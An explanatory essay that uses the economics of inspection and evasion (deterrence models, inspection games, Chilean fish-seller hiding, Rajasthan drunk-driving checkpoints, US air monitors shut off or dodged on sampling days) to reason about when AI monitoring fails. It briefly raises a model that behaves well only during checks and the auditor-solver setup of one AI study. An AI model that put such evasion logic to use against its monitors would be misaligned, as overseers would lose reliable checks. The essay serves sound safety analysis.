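# What the evasion of human regulators tells us about when AI monitoring fails

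## How monitoring deters, and when it should fail

In the economics of regulation, monitoring means checking what others do in order to influence their behavior. Tax offices audit returns, environmental agencies measure the air around factories, and bank supervisors read lenders' books. Some of the people and firms being inspected respond by obeying, while others keep breaking the rule but change when, where or how they do it so that the checks miss it. Economists have measured such adaptation for decades, sometimes with randomized trials in which a lottery decides whom the inspectors visit.

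Companies that build artificial intelligence check what their AI models do, partly with the help of other AI models, while the models being checked grow more capable. Whether experience with monitoring people and firms can predict when those checks will stop working depends on how specific the prediction must be. A prediction may give only the direction of an effect, such as violations rising when inspectors get worse at spotting them. It may name conditions for failure, such as the monitored party being able to tell a check from ordinary business. Or it may give a number, such as the lowest detection rate at which checks still deter anyone. Evidence that establishes the direction of an effect can be useless for estimating such a number.

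It also matters whether the evader is an AI company or an AI system. An AI company is a regulated firm with revenue to protect and lawyers who can contest a fine, so evidence about factories or banks carries over to it roughly as well as to a firm in any other new industry. An AI system is a program that nobody can fine, so evidence about taxpayers applies to it only by analogy.

The strength of the analogy depends on how AI systems come to behave as they do. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running code. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure rates the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. People cannot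 read everything a model produces, so developers sometimes have a second model read it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study such a pair, in which a "solver" answers a question and an "auditor" decides whether to send the answer on for a fuller check. They apply the economics of crime to the pair, but they use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more probable, so the model need not think about penalties.

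Monitoring can provide information as well as deter. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that also learns a firm's quality through costly inspections. Much of the testing that AI developers do before a release is likewise meant to find out what the model does. A monitored party that behaves well only during checks defeats both uses, but the theory of deterrence is better developed.

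### The deterrence condition

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated lawbreaking like any other economic choice. A person offends if the expected utility of the offence exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and p is the probability of conviction, the expected utility of the offence is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). For a risk-neutral person, this simplifies to Y − p·f, so only the product of probability and punishment matters. Risk-averse offenders respond more to the punishment than to the probability, while risk-seeking offenders respond more to the probability.

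For monitoring it helps to split Becker's p in two. A check has to take place, and it has to recognise the violation. Let q be the check rate, the probability that the monitor checks a given act at all, and d the recognition rate, the probability that a check recognises a violation when there is one. If the violation is worth v to the violator, who keeps that gain in any case, and a catch costs the violator a penalty F, then monitoring deters a risk-neutral violator when

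q · d · F ≥ v.

If the gain from a violation is v = 1 and the penalty is F = 10, then with a recognition rate d of 0.9, a check rate q of 11% is enough to deter, since 0.11 × 0.9 × 10 is about 1. If d drops to 0.1, the monitor has to check every act. Below 0.1, even checking every act isn't enough, because the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. The critical value, d = v/F, is the simplest form a numerical prediction of failure could take. A bigger budget can raise q, but it doesn't raise d if the inspectors don't know what to look for. A growing capability gap (the difference in skill, knowledge or computing power between the monitored party and its monitor) is therefore a different problem from a shortage of inspectors.

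A higher penalty F can compensate for a low recognition rate. Doubling F to 20 halves the critical recognition rate to 0.05. Becker argued that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish the few who are caught very hard. He also reported that judges commonly believe certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk. Penalties are also limited because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

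A less obvious problem with high penalties is that they make evasion worth paying for. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, describes firms that invest in being hard to inspect. One of his examples is a plant that maintains "sanitised areas", which are redundant but clean, for inspectors to look at. Suppose one illegal outlet sits among twenty legal ones and the inspector can test only one outlet per visit. The recognition rate is then 1/21, a little under 5%, which with the numbers above is too low to deter the plant. Building the dummy outlets is a defensive action, meaning a costly step that lowers the chance of being caught without ending the violation. A violator who can cut the recognition rate from d₁ to d₂ saves q·F·(d₁ − d₂) in expected penalties, so the step is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Because this saving grows with both q and F, more frequent checks and heavier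 fines deter violations at a given d but also raise the return on lowering d.

### When neither side can commit

The deterrence condition takes the check rate as fixed, but someone has to choose it and pay for the checks. Suppose each check costs the monitor k and each catch is worth B to it. If everyone complies, checking wastes money, so the monitor would rather stop. Once it stops, violations go unpunished and become widespread. Checking is then worthwhile again, which makes compliance the better choice. Because no pair of fixed choices is stable, both sides randomize in what game theorists call the inspection game.

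In equilibrium, each side randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two options. The violator is indifferent when the expected penalty, qdF, equals the gain, v, so q = v/(dF). If a share r of acts are violations, the monitor is indifferent when the expected value of a check, rdB, equals its cost, k, so r = k/(dB). With v = 1, F = 10, k = 1 and B = 20, the equilibrium changes as follows.

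| Recognition rate d | Check rate q | Violation rate r | Catches per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 6% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 5 |

As recognition worsens, violations rise gradually from about 6% to 50%. Once d falls below 0.1, everyone violates even though the monitor checks everything. Below d = k/B = 0.05, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the monitor stops.

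The last column shows catches per check, which equal r·d. This is k/B whatever the recognition rate, so catches per check stay flat while violations multiply. This assumes that the monitor knows its own d and adjusts. Suppose instead that it keeps checking 11% of acts while d falls unnoticed from 0.9 to 0.02. Everyone now violates, yet 100 checks bring two catches instead of five, and the monitor could easily mistake the drop for better compliance. To find out, it would need a second, independent measure of the same behaviour that the monitored party does not know about or cannot influence.

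Another oddity is that the violation rate depends on neither v nor F. If the penalty doubles, the monitor checks half as often and the violation rate stays the same. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this as a serious problem for deterrence policy and tries to resolve it using evolutionary game theory, where strategies spread according to their payoffs.

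In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the solver and auditor play the same game. If false alarms carry no penalty and every audit reaches the right verdict, the equilibrium is q = v/F with a violation rate of k/B, which matches the formulas above at d = 1. Here v is the advantage training gives a persuasive wrong answer, and F is the gap between the rewards for a good and a bad verdict. They add that training does not reliably settle at this equilibrium, because the two models change gradually in response to each other. They therefore let a third program keep adjusting the rewards, which cut the solver's hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by as much as 52% in programming tasks. The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so it offers some support for the incentive logic but hardly any guidance about an auditor far weaker than its solver.

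### What commitment buys

A monitor does much better if it can announce a strategy and commit to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. In the example with d = 0.9, suppose the monitor commits to checking 12% of acts, slightly above the 11% that leaves violators indifferent. The expected penalty is then 1.08 against a gain of 1, so violations fall from 6% to zero. The commitment is hard to keep because the monitor has to keep paying for checks that never catch anyone. An agency that has to justify its budget by its catches will be tempted to check less.

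The inspector may commit to a lottery over when to visit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods and an inspectee who can count the visits. The smallest case has two periods and one visit. If the inspectee loses as much when caught as it gains from a successful violation, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/3. The probability is below 1/2 because a visit in the first period leaves the inspectee free to violate in the second. Without commitment, the inspectee also randomizes. If the inspector commits to the same lottery, the inspectee acts legally while a visit remains and violates only after seeing it used.

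Commitment also restores the ordinary intuition that heavier penalties help the monitor. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an auditor that commits in advance to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, such as an applicant's statement that she owns less than $2,000 and so qualifies for a benefit. Heavier penalties or cheaper audits can then only help the auditor, even if claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. But in this model auditing a false claim always exposes it, so d is 1. Commitment does not help a monitor whose recognition rate, d, is below v/F.

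### Announced and concentrated checks

A monitor with few checks can sometimes deter more sites by concentrating the checks on a publicly named group than by spreading them secretly over everyone. The deterrence condition shows why. With v = 1, F = 10 and d = 0.9 as before, suppose the monitor has five checks for every hundred sites. If it spreads them evenly, the expected penalty at each site is 0.45, and nobody complies. If it instead names 45 sites and randomly assigns the five checks among them, each of the 45 faces a check rate of 11% and complies, while the other 55 still don't. The monitor has to announce the 45, because if it chose them in secret, every site would still expect a 5% check rate. With twelve checks per hundred sites, an even spread is better because it deters everyone. Concentrating checks also helps less when recognition is poor. At d = 0.1, the same five checks deter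 only five sites.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) made the argument about school exams, using speeding drivers as a metaphor. Pupils who find learning hard will not study a whole subject when each topic has only a small chance of being tested, so the teacher does better to announce exactly what the test requires. If pupils learn easily, that small chance is enough to make them study, and keeping the questions secret can get them to learn the whole subject.

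Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) worked out the general case in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. They begin with 100 citizens, of whom half would never commit a crime and half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If the police choose whom to check at random, all 50 crime-prone people offend. Suppose the police instead announce that they will check the 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality. Then everyone with brown eyes obeys the law, and only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes offend. The crime rate falls from 1/2 to 1/4 with the same number of checks.

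Whether concentrating checks works in a real population depends on how crime responds to additional checks. If the first few checks deter little and later ones deter more, concentrating them on some groups deters more crime than spreading them evenly. The police should treat everyone alike if the first few checks deter the most. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, except in knife-edge cases, the best policy requires at most two levels of intensity. Their proof assumes that the police can commit to a policy, that people know how intensely their own group is watched, and that nobody can switch groups.

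Such a crackdown is random but predictable. A check is random if the monitor draws its time or target by lot, and unpredictable if the monitored party cannot foresee it, whether or not it was drawn by lot. The police pick the brown-eyed group at random, but once they announce the choice, brown-eyed citizens can predict their checks perfectly. These checks also differ from targeted checks, which go to suspected violators on the monitor's judgement or by a risk score. Some criminologists defend crackdowns on different grounds and want motorists to be as unsure as possible about where and when the police will appear. Unlike the argument in Eeckhout and colleagues, theirs relies on people misjudging the risk.

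Belgian police practice partially tests the theory. Between 2000 and 2003, the police in Eastern Flanders announced some of their radar controls, naming a stretch of highway and a six-hour window, on a schedule they had fixed at least a month ahead. On the A10 highway, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of passing an active radar from 0.8% to 20%. The share of drivers speeding there fell by 5 to 15.5% of its usual level, depending on the statistical model, and by 8 to 18.7% on a second highway, the A14. These effects are modest for a roughly twentyfold increase in the chance of a check. The budget for tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, and the police responded as the theory prescribes, by announcing far more controls (337 instead of 66) and keeping the intensity of each about the same.

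But the announcements did not say which direction of traffic the radar machine faced, and the police hid the machine, so that drivers could not brake for it and speed up again once past it. Avoiding the whole stretch was also unattractive, because the alternative was country roads with traffic lights and limits of 50 to 90 km/h.

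## Fish sellers in Chile: predictable and frequent inspections

Fish sellers in Chile have more ways to adapt than Belgian drivers passing a hidden radar machine. Chile bans the catching and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. The ban is hard to enforce at sea because small-scale fishermen go out at night from hundreds of scattered villages and have organised against government limits on fishing. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, therefore chose to inspect the market stalls where most people buy hake. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial of these inspections during the September 2015 ban. The trial helps show whether sellers benefit from foreseeing an inspection, and whether extra inspections can do harm by showing sellers how inspectors work. The basic deterrence condition leaves out both questions.

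### The trial and its mystery shoppers

Most hake reaches customers through outdoor markets called ferias. Each group of sellers, called a circuit, moves between several ferias on fixed days of the week. The trial covered 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago, and a lottery assigned 83 of them to inspection. Two inspectors would visit every fish stall in a market, confiscate any illegal hake and fine the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. Sellers already knew about the ban, so the main change in 2015 was that inspectors came regularly.

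The researchers varied the schedule and frequency of the inspections. In 39 circuits, the inspectors kept to a consistent schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine in the morning. In the other 44, the researchers drew the day at random each week to make the visits unpredictable. Separately, they assigned 34 circuits to two visits a week and 49 to one. They also ran a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking the public to respect the ban. They assigned the campaign by lottery too, so some circuits had only inspections, some had only the campaign, and some had both or neither.

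To find out what sellers did when no inspector was there, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer, and they asked for hake whether or not it was on display. The shoppers did not know which circuits were under inspection, and the inspectors did not know about the study. The researchers never told Sernapesca which sellers had offered hake. The roughly 900 shopper visits are therefore an independent measure of the behaviour the inspectors were checking.

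Inspectors reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, which Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak put at a third of the rate shoppers found. Over the whole month, shoppers could buy hake at 26% of stalls, which would make the ratio closer to two-fifths. If we take the ratio as the recognition rate, d was between 0.3 and 0.4. This estimate is rough because inspectors and shoppers didn't visit the same stalls on the same days, and some sellers may have left their hake at home when they expected an inspector.

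Inspectors also made fewer visits than planned. They recorded no visits in about 31% of the 83 circuits assigned to inspection, and the average across all 83 was 2.5 visits in the month. High-frequency circuits averaged about 4.1 visits and low-frequency circuits about 1.4. Some visits may be missing from the inspectors' logbooks.

### How an inspection can teach evasion

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain their results with a model in which each inspection affects a seller in two opposite ways. It raises her estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages her from selling. It also gives her a chance to watch them search, which makes selling safer.

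In each period the seller can sell openly, sell defensively or not sell hake at all. Selling brings a gain v. An inspector visits with probability θ, which is the check rate q, and the fine, Ω in their notation, is the penalty F. If the hake is on open display, a visit always leads to a fine, so d = 1. For a cost c the seller can take a defensive action that saves her from the fine with probability g, which lowers d to 1 − g. She doesn't know the true check rate and acts on her own estimate of it, q̂. Her expected payoffs are

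- v − q̂F if she sells openly,
- v − q̂(1 − g)F − c if she sells defensively,
- 0 if she does not sell.

She forms her estimate by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. She starts as if she had already seen *a* visits in *n* periods, so after *t* more periods with *Y* visits, her estimate is *q̂* = (*a* + *Y*)/(*n* + *t*). Each visit also raises *g*, because it can reveal a weakness, for instance that inspectors rarely look in the coolers at the back of a stall. The model assumes that *g* levels off below 1, so no defensive action becomes foolproof.

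While g is below c/v, defensive selling is never worth its cost, and the seller stops once q̂ exceeds v/F. Once g passes c/v, she stops only when q̂ exceeds a higher threshold, (v − c)/((1 − g)F). In the published simulations, the fine F is 18, the defensive action's cost c is 0.1, and g can rise to 0.7. The seller first estimates the check rate at 5%, with as much confidence as if she had watched the market for 40 periods. Suppose she gains v = 1.3 from each period of selling and an inspector comes every second period.

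| Periods | Visits so far | Check rate she expects | Chance that the defensive action works | Expected check rate that would stop her | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 7% | Sells openly |
| 8 | 4 | 13% | 1% | 7% | Does not sell |
| 16 | 8 | 18% | 69% | 21% | Sells defensively |
| 28 | 14 | 24% | 70% | 22% | Does not sell |

The seller stops after the first few visits and starts again around period 14, when she has learned to hide the fish. Around period 25 she gives up for good, because she has learned that visits are too frequent for selling to be worthwhile even when she hides the fish. If the inspector comes in only three periods out of ten, the seller learns more slowly and doesn't resume until about period 23, but then sells until about period 88. With more frequent visits, she learns sooner both how to evade and that evasion isn't worthwhile. In the published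 simulation, which averages over sellers with different gains, the higher frequency does worse between periods 12 and 24 and better after that.

Once the seller has nothing left to learn, g is at its maximum and the model reduces to the ordinary deterrence condition, under which inspections deter her if q(1 − g)F is at least v − c. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from the market data. The model therefore supports the claim that frequent checks can do worse for a while, but it can't be used to estimate how many weeks or visits the disadvantage would last in a real market.

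The model also covers where to inspect when a circuit alternates between two markets. As with the police crackdowns, scarce checks deter more when inspectors concentrate them, but here a number of checks that was enough for both markets can become too few as sellers learn to hide. In the example, a seller who hasn't yet learned to hide stops selling at a check rate of about 7% in a market, while an experienced one stops at about 22%. If the check rates in the two markets add up to 30%, an even split gives each market 15%, which stops sales in both at first. Once the sellers have learned to hide, 15% stops nobody, and the inspectors do better to make all their visits to one market.

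### Predictable and unpredictable visits

The estimates below compare inspected circuits with circuits that had neither inspections nor the campaign. They give the percentage-point change in the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake. The standard error measures how far an estimate could be off by chance, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is compatible with no effect.

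| Inspections | Hake that shoppers could buy | Change (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schedules, no campaign | Fresh and on display | −17.8 | 8.2 |
| All schedules, no campaign | Any, including hidden or "frozen" | −13.0 | 8.9 |
| Predictable | Any | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | Any | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| High frequency | Any | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Low frequency | Any | −16.2 | 9.0 |

About 43% of sellers in the comparison circuits offered hake before the inspections began, so a fall of 17.8 points in visible sales is large. The fall in all sales is 13.0 points, which could be due to chance. A regulator who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated its success by more than a third. Defensive selling explains part of the gap between the two figures. Some of the gap also comes from the comparison circuits, where a few sellers offered "frozen" hake in the first week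 of September and then stopped, apparently because no inspectors had come. This made the drop in all sales look bigger in those circuits, and so made the effect of inspections look smaller.

Unpredictable visits reduced all sales by 13.2 points more than predictable ones. If the two schedules worked equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in 3.6% of such trials (p = 0.036). Circuits on unpredictable schedules received slightly more visits, about 2.7 on average against 2.4, but this difference is too small to explain much of the gap. The result holds after correcting for stalls that closed during the month, which shoppers could not visit. Sernapesca paid about 10% more for the unpredictable schedule because it had to keep staff on call, but the researchers estimate that it spent only $4.51 per hake saved, compared with $13.11 on the predictable schedule.

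The lottery supports the conclusion that unpredictability helped, but the evidence on how sellers exploited the predictable schedule is weaker. In the model, they move their sales to the market that inspectors leave alone. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak looked for such a shift by comparing the same circuit on different weekdays. In circuits with more than two markets, hake availability on uninspected weekdays rose by 29 points relative to inspected weekdays between the first and second halves of the month (standard error 13.9). However, in the first half these circuits had offered hake about 30 points less often on uninspected weekdays, so the change only made the two kinds of day about equal. Sernapesca also chose the markets within each circuit itself, partly for convenience, rather than by lottery.

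### Hiding and "freezing"

The shoppers found that sellers commonly tried to avoid fines in two ways. Some kept hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have had it since August, before the ban. The ban covers frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a seller who said this. Many of these sellers assured the shoppers that the fish was actually fresh. The researchers had not expected this second tactic and learned of it from the shoppers' early reports.

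Both actions lower d, but at different points in the check. The inspector fails to find hidden fish, while he sees "frozen" fish and accepts an excuse for it. More thorough searches would help against hiding but not against freezing, where inspectors needed to apply the rule as written. Both actions also make the fish harder to sell, because hidden fish attracts fewer customers and customers prefer fresh fish to frozen.

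Sellers hid hake or offered it "frozen" specifically to evade inspectors. After the inspections began, 7.2% of sellers in inspected circuits offered "frozen" hake and 3.2% offered hidden hake. Shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in circuits that had only the public campaign, or in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres, about 4% of sellers hid or froze fish (p = 0.02 for the difference from the distant markets). News of the inspections, and perhaps of how to evade them, seems to have spread, so sellers may learn from inspections of others.

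Defensive selling also became more common with time and with visits. By the last week of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid or froze it, and after a fourth visit virtually all of them did. There was no similar rise in circuits without inspections, so time alone cannot explain it. But these percentages leave out stalls that had stopped selling hake. If inspections led open sellers to stop, the share of defensive sellers among the rest would rise even if nobody learned anything new. The number of visits up to a given day also depended partly on the inspectors, who did not always keep to the plan.

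Real August stocks do not seem to explain the frozen hake. Sellers offered more of it in the second half of September than in the first, although keeping August fish for longer would have cost them more. Stalls with freezers were also no more likely to offer it than stalls without them.

Sellers had no comparable reason to adapt to the public campaign, which lowered v, the gain from selling, by making customers less willing to buy. On its own, the campaign reduced all hake sales by 13.1 points (standard error 7.4), almost exactly as much as inspections did, and at a slightly lower cost per fish. The government later expanded it. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by the research network that supported the trial, reports that Sernapesca also made its inspections of the most important markets less predictable.

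### Whether frequent checks backfire

*Slippery Fish* is best known for the surprising claim that inspectors can do better by coming less often, but the difference between its low-frequency and high-frequency results is not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The estimates favor less frequent visits, with a fall of 16.2 points at low frequency and 7.0 points at high frequency. Correcting for stalls that closed changes the falls to 14.8 and 9.2 points, which narrows the gap from 9.2 points to 5.6. The paper's abstract and J-PAL's summary both state the result without noting that the difference is not significant. The same uncertainty applies to the estimated cost of saving one hake, which is $17.79 at high frequency and $4.13 at low frequency.

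The timing of the effect gives some further support to the claim that sellers learned. Frequent and infrequent inspections reduced hake sales by similar amounts early in the month, but by the end sellers under frequent inspection were selling more. Learning would produce this pattern. However, the researchers did not specify their tests of learning in advance. The earlier version of the paper, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2019), had only an informal framework, which drew on the economist Deniz Okat's theoretical argument that every audit lets the audited party study the auditor's method. The researchers added the formal model later, when they already had their results. Its prediction about frequency is also hard to disprove, because the model allows more frequent visits to either raise or lower sales in the short run.

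Another limit is that the ban lasts a month. In the model, frequent checks again work better than less frequent ones once sellers find that even their best tricks leave them too exposed, and September may have ended before that could happen. Over a whole year, frequent checks might have worked better. Sellers might also have found new tricks, which the model leaves out by capping g. Inspectors could adapt too, by opening the coolers or refusing to accept that the fish was caught in August, but in the model they never change how they search.

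The trial therefore gives good evidence that inspections led sellers to evade, but much weaker evidence that what sellers learned from extra inspections outweighed the deterrent effect. Sellers can learn from inspections because they remember earlier visits, just as the staff of an AI company remember earlier evaluations. An AI model retains nothing from a test unless its developer trains it on the outcome or gives it a record of what happened.

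### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

In a larger trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011, police compared fixed and rotating checkpoints for drunk drivers, and more frequent checks did not backfire. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. A lottery assigned 147 of the 223 participating police stations to hold checkpoints. Before the lottery, each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Stations with fixed checkpoints always used the top-ranked place, on the weekday the chief thought best. Stations with rotating checkpoints moved among all three places on randomly chosen days. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week and the length of the campaign from one to three months.

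Drivers had almost no experience of such checks. Surveyors spent 925 nights at stations outside the campaign and saw police hold a checkpoint on only seven of those nights. Within the campaign, police held 63% of the assigned checkpoints that surveyors went to observe.

During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. The paper's abstract presents these figures as the effect of rotating checkpoints alone, but its tables show larger effects for rotating checkpoints. At stations with rotating checkpoints, night accidents fell by 35%, or 0.0116 a day per station (standard error 0.0038). At stations with fixed checkpoints, they fell by 0.0027 a day (standard error 0.0039), which is compatible with no effect. The difference between the two designs is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Night deaths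 fell by 36% with rotating checkpoints, but that estimate is less certain (p just under 0.08) and does not differ significantly from the estimate for fixed ones. The trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, dates from years after the fieldwork and already describes the results, so it cannot show that the comparisons were chosen in advance.

Accident reports cover a station's whole area, so unlike the number of drunk drivers caught, they can show whether drivers stopped drinking or just changed roads. At stations with fixed checkpoints, each additional checkpoint per week went with about 0.5 fewer drunk drivers caught per night, compared with an overall average of 1.3. Accidents there hardly fell, so the drop in catches was weak evidence that drivers had stopped drinking. At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell substantially,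 but catches did not decline as checkpoints became more frequent. As in the inspection game, the number of people caught per check is a poor guide to how many are breaking the law.

With rotating checkpoints, night accidents fell by about 30% at one checkpoint a week, 31% at two and 46% at three. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that frequency helped, and the figures for deaths show no steady pattern, but there is no sign that frequent checks did harm. A likely reason for the contrast with Chile is that fish sellers learn more useful things from a check than drivers do. A seller who watches an inspector search her stall learns where he doesn't look. A driver learns mainly that the police are on this road tonight, which is of little use if the next checkpoint may be on another road. Neither trial tested this explanation directly.

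The rotating design in India covered three roads instead of one, so the result there does not measure the effect of unpredictability alone. A predictable schedule that visited all three in turn might have achieved part of the gain. In Chile, the unpredictable schedule also tended to spread visits over more days of the week.

Banerjee and colleagues go further than the Chilean study by estimating what drivers believed. They use a bandit model, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option mainly by trying it. They estimate that drivers at first expected a crackdown to last only about three days. They also estimate that, if a crackdown was under way, drivers put the chance of a checkpoint on a given night at 14.5% on the most popular road and 6.2% on the third. In the model, drivers facing fixed checkpoints return to the third road after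 a while and find no police there. Few risk the second road, where they expect more checks and hold that belief more firmly. This fits the evidence from a final checkpoint, which police held on the second road at every participating station, including those that had never checked it before.

The best policy depends heavily on these beliefs. In the researchers' simulations, the best campaign for drivers who expect little enforcement spreads 20 checkpoints over 100 days, with only 40% of them on the most popular road, and reduces drunk driving by 67%. If drivers already have an accurate idea of how the police operate, the best campaign lasts only 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road, and reduces drunk driving by 97%. These percentages are much less certain than the trial's own results, because the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint has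 a standard error almost as large as the estimate. Even in that second campaign, the police have to keep a tenth of the checkpoints for the other two roads, because drivers who knew that nobody checked those roads would switch to them at once.

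## Air-pollution monitors in the United States and China

Drivers in Rajasthan had to guess where the police would be, but for decades American polluters could look up when the government would measure the air, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates before each year began. A working air monitor measures whatever air reaches it, so its recognition rate is close to 1, unlike that of the inspectors in Chile. Evaders therefore have to pollute when or where no monitor is running, or control the monitor. This makes evidence on air monitoring relevant to predictability and independence, but hardly at all to the capability gap.

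### The one-day-in-six calendar

Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits for pollutants in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. For fine particles, known as PM2.5, one of the main limits in the 2000s was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county exceeds a limit, the EPA can declare it a "nonattainment" area. Its factories then face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines, and if the problem persists, the EPA can block federal money for roads.

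Most particle monitors of that period drew air through a filter, which a technician had to collect and a laboratory had to weigh. A site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites run intermittently. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of particle monitors ran every sixth day. At the end of each year, the agency published the sampling dates for the next.

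Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. A NASA satellite passes over the United States at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. The measurements are coarse, because each one covers a square of 10 by 10 kilometres and the whole column of air, including particles far above the ground. But neither factories nor officials can tamper with them, and they cover sampled and unsampled days alike. The sampling dates also rotate through the days of the week, so weekly patterns in traffic or production can't explain a difference between sampled and unsampled days.

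Across 1,193 sites on the six-day cycle, particle levels were 1.6% higher on unsampled days. They were flat for five days and then dropped on the sampling day. The gap is small, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Zou found no such gap near sites that sampled every day, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so a gap of 1.6% at those sites remains possible. Better evidence comes from 490 sites that closed during the period. The gap around them was 2.1% while they were operating and disappeared after they closed (−0.1%, with a standard error of 0.6 points). Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same sampling calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit in outdoor air.

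After a monitor closed, the air got dirtier on the former sampling days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on sampling days without emitting more later to compensate, so pollution on unsampled days was probably close to what it would have been with no monitor.

### Who was adapting

The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely from month to month. It exceeded 7% when a county's PM2.5 reading for the previous month was above 15 micrograms, and disappeared when that reading was far below the limit. A county could pass because of a 7% gap. If the gap lasted all year and the air held 15.6 micrograms on unsampled days, the county's true average would be about 15.4, which is over the limit, but its monitor would record 14.6.

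This timing suggests that local governments are responsible. The penalties fall on a whole county, so a factory that cuts production on a sampling day bears the full cost but shares the benefit with every other polluter nearby. Factories also don't usually have last month's readings, whereas local agencies collect them and forecast air quality for the coming days.

Zou's direct evidence of official involvement comes from public pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Local agencies have some discretion over when to issue them. In data covering 346 cities and other areas between 2004 and 2013, a warning was 10% more likely to begin on a sampling day than on another day. That difference amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, far too few to account for the pollution gap, but the timing suggests that some agencies considered the sampling schedule. Officials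 may also have asked factories to cut production on sampling days, but Zou had no data on such requests.

The places with the largest gaps had a reason to adapt and the means to do it. They had dirtier air, a history of violating the limits, and monitors on the six-day cycle. They were also more likely to have many jobs in wood products, an industry whose plants run at only about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production between days. Power plants emit more particles, but many run around the clock, and stopping one for a day is expensive. This fits the earlier condition for when defensive actions are worthwhile, since counties far below the limit had hardly any penalty to avoid and stopping a coal plant cost too much.

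### Switching the monitor off

Daily monitoring eliminates scheduled gaps in sampling, but the agency that runs the monitor can still switch it off. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its required data each quarter, for maintenance or breakdowns, and ignores the missing days when it judges compliance. An agency that expects a smoggy day could therefore lower its recorded average by scheduling maintenance for that day.

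In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for such shutdowns around pollution warnings, which show when local officials expect bad air. They compared how often each monitor recorded data in the seven days around a warning with how often it did several weeks before and after. They then repeated the comparison 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates to see how often a drop of that size would occur by chance.

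Mu and colleagues' first case was a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013 it stopped for 13 days, just as a politically motivated closure of lanes to the George Washington Bridge was causing huge traffic jams nearby. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and Mu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. However, the monitor had a suspicious record. It normally produced data on 88% of days. Across 21 warnings between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by 10 percentage points in the week around a warning (p = 0.014), and by almost 29 points on the day of the warning and the day before.

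They then applied the test to 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. About 11.7%, or roughly 159 monitors, had a p-value of 0.05 or less, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Up to 68 of these could be false alarms, so the test is better at showing that selective shutdowns happen than at identifying who is responsible. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole group, because the excess came from monitors that recorded less data around warnings, not more. Flagged monitors were also concentrated in certain cities. The Phoenix area had 23 among its 86 monitors, while Chicago and Philadelphia had very few despite having many monitors. Monitors in nonattainment counties were more likely to be flagged.

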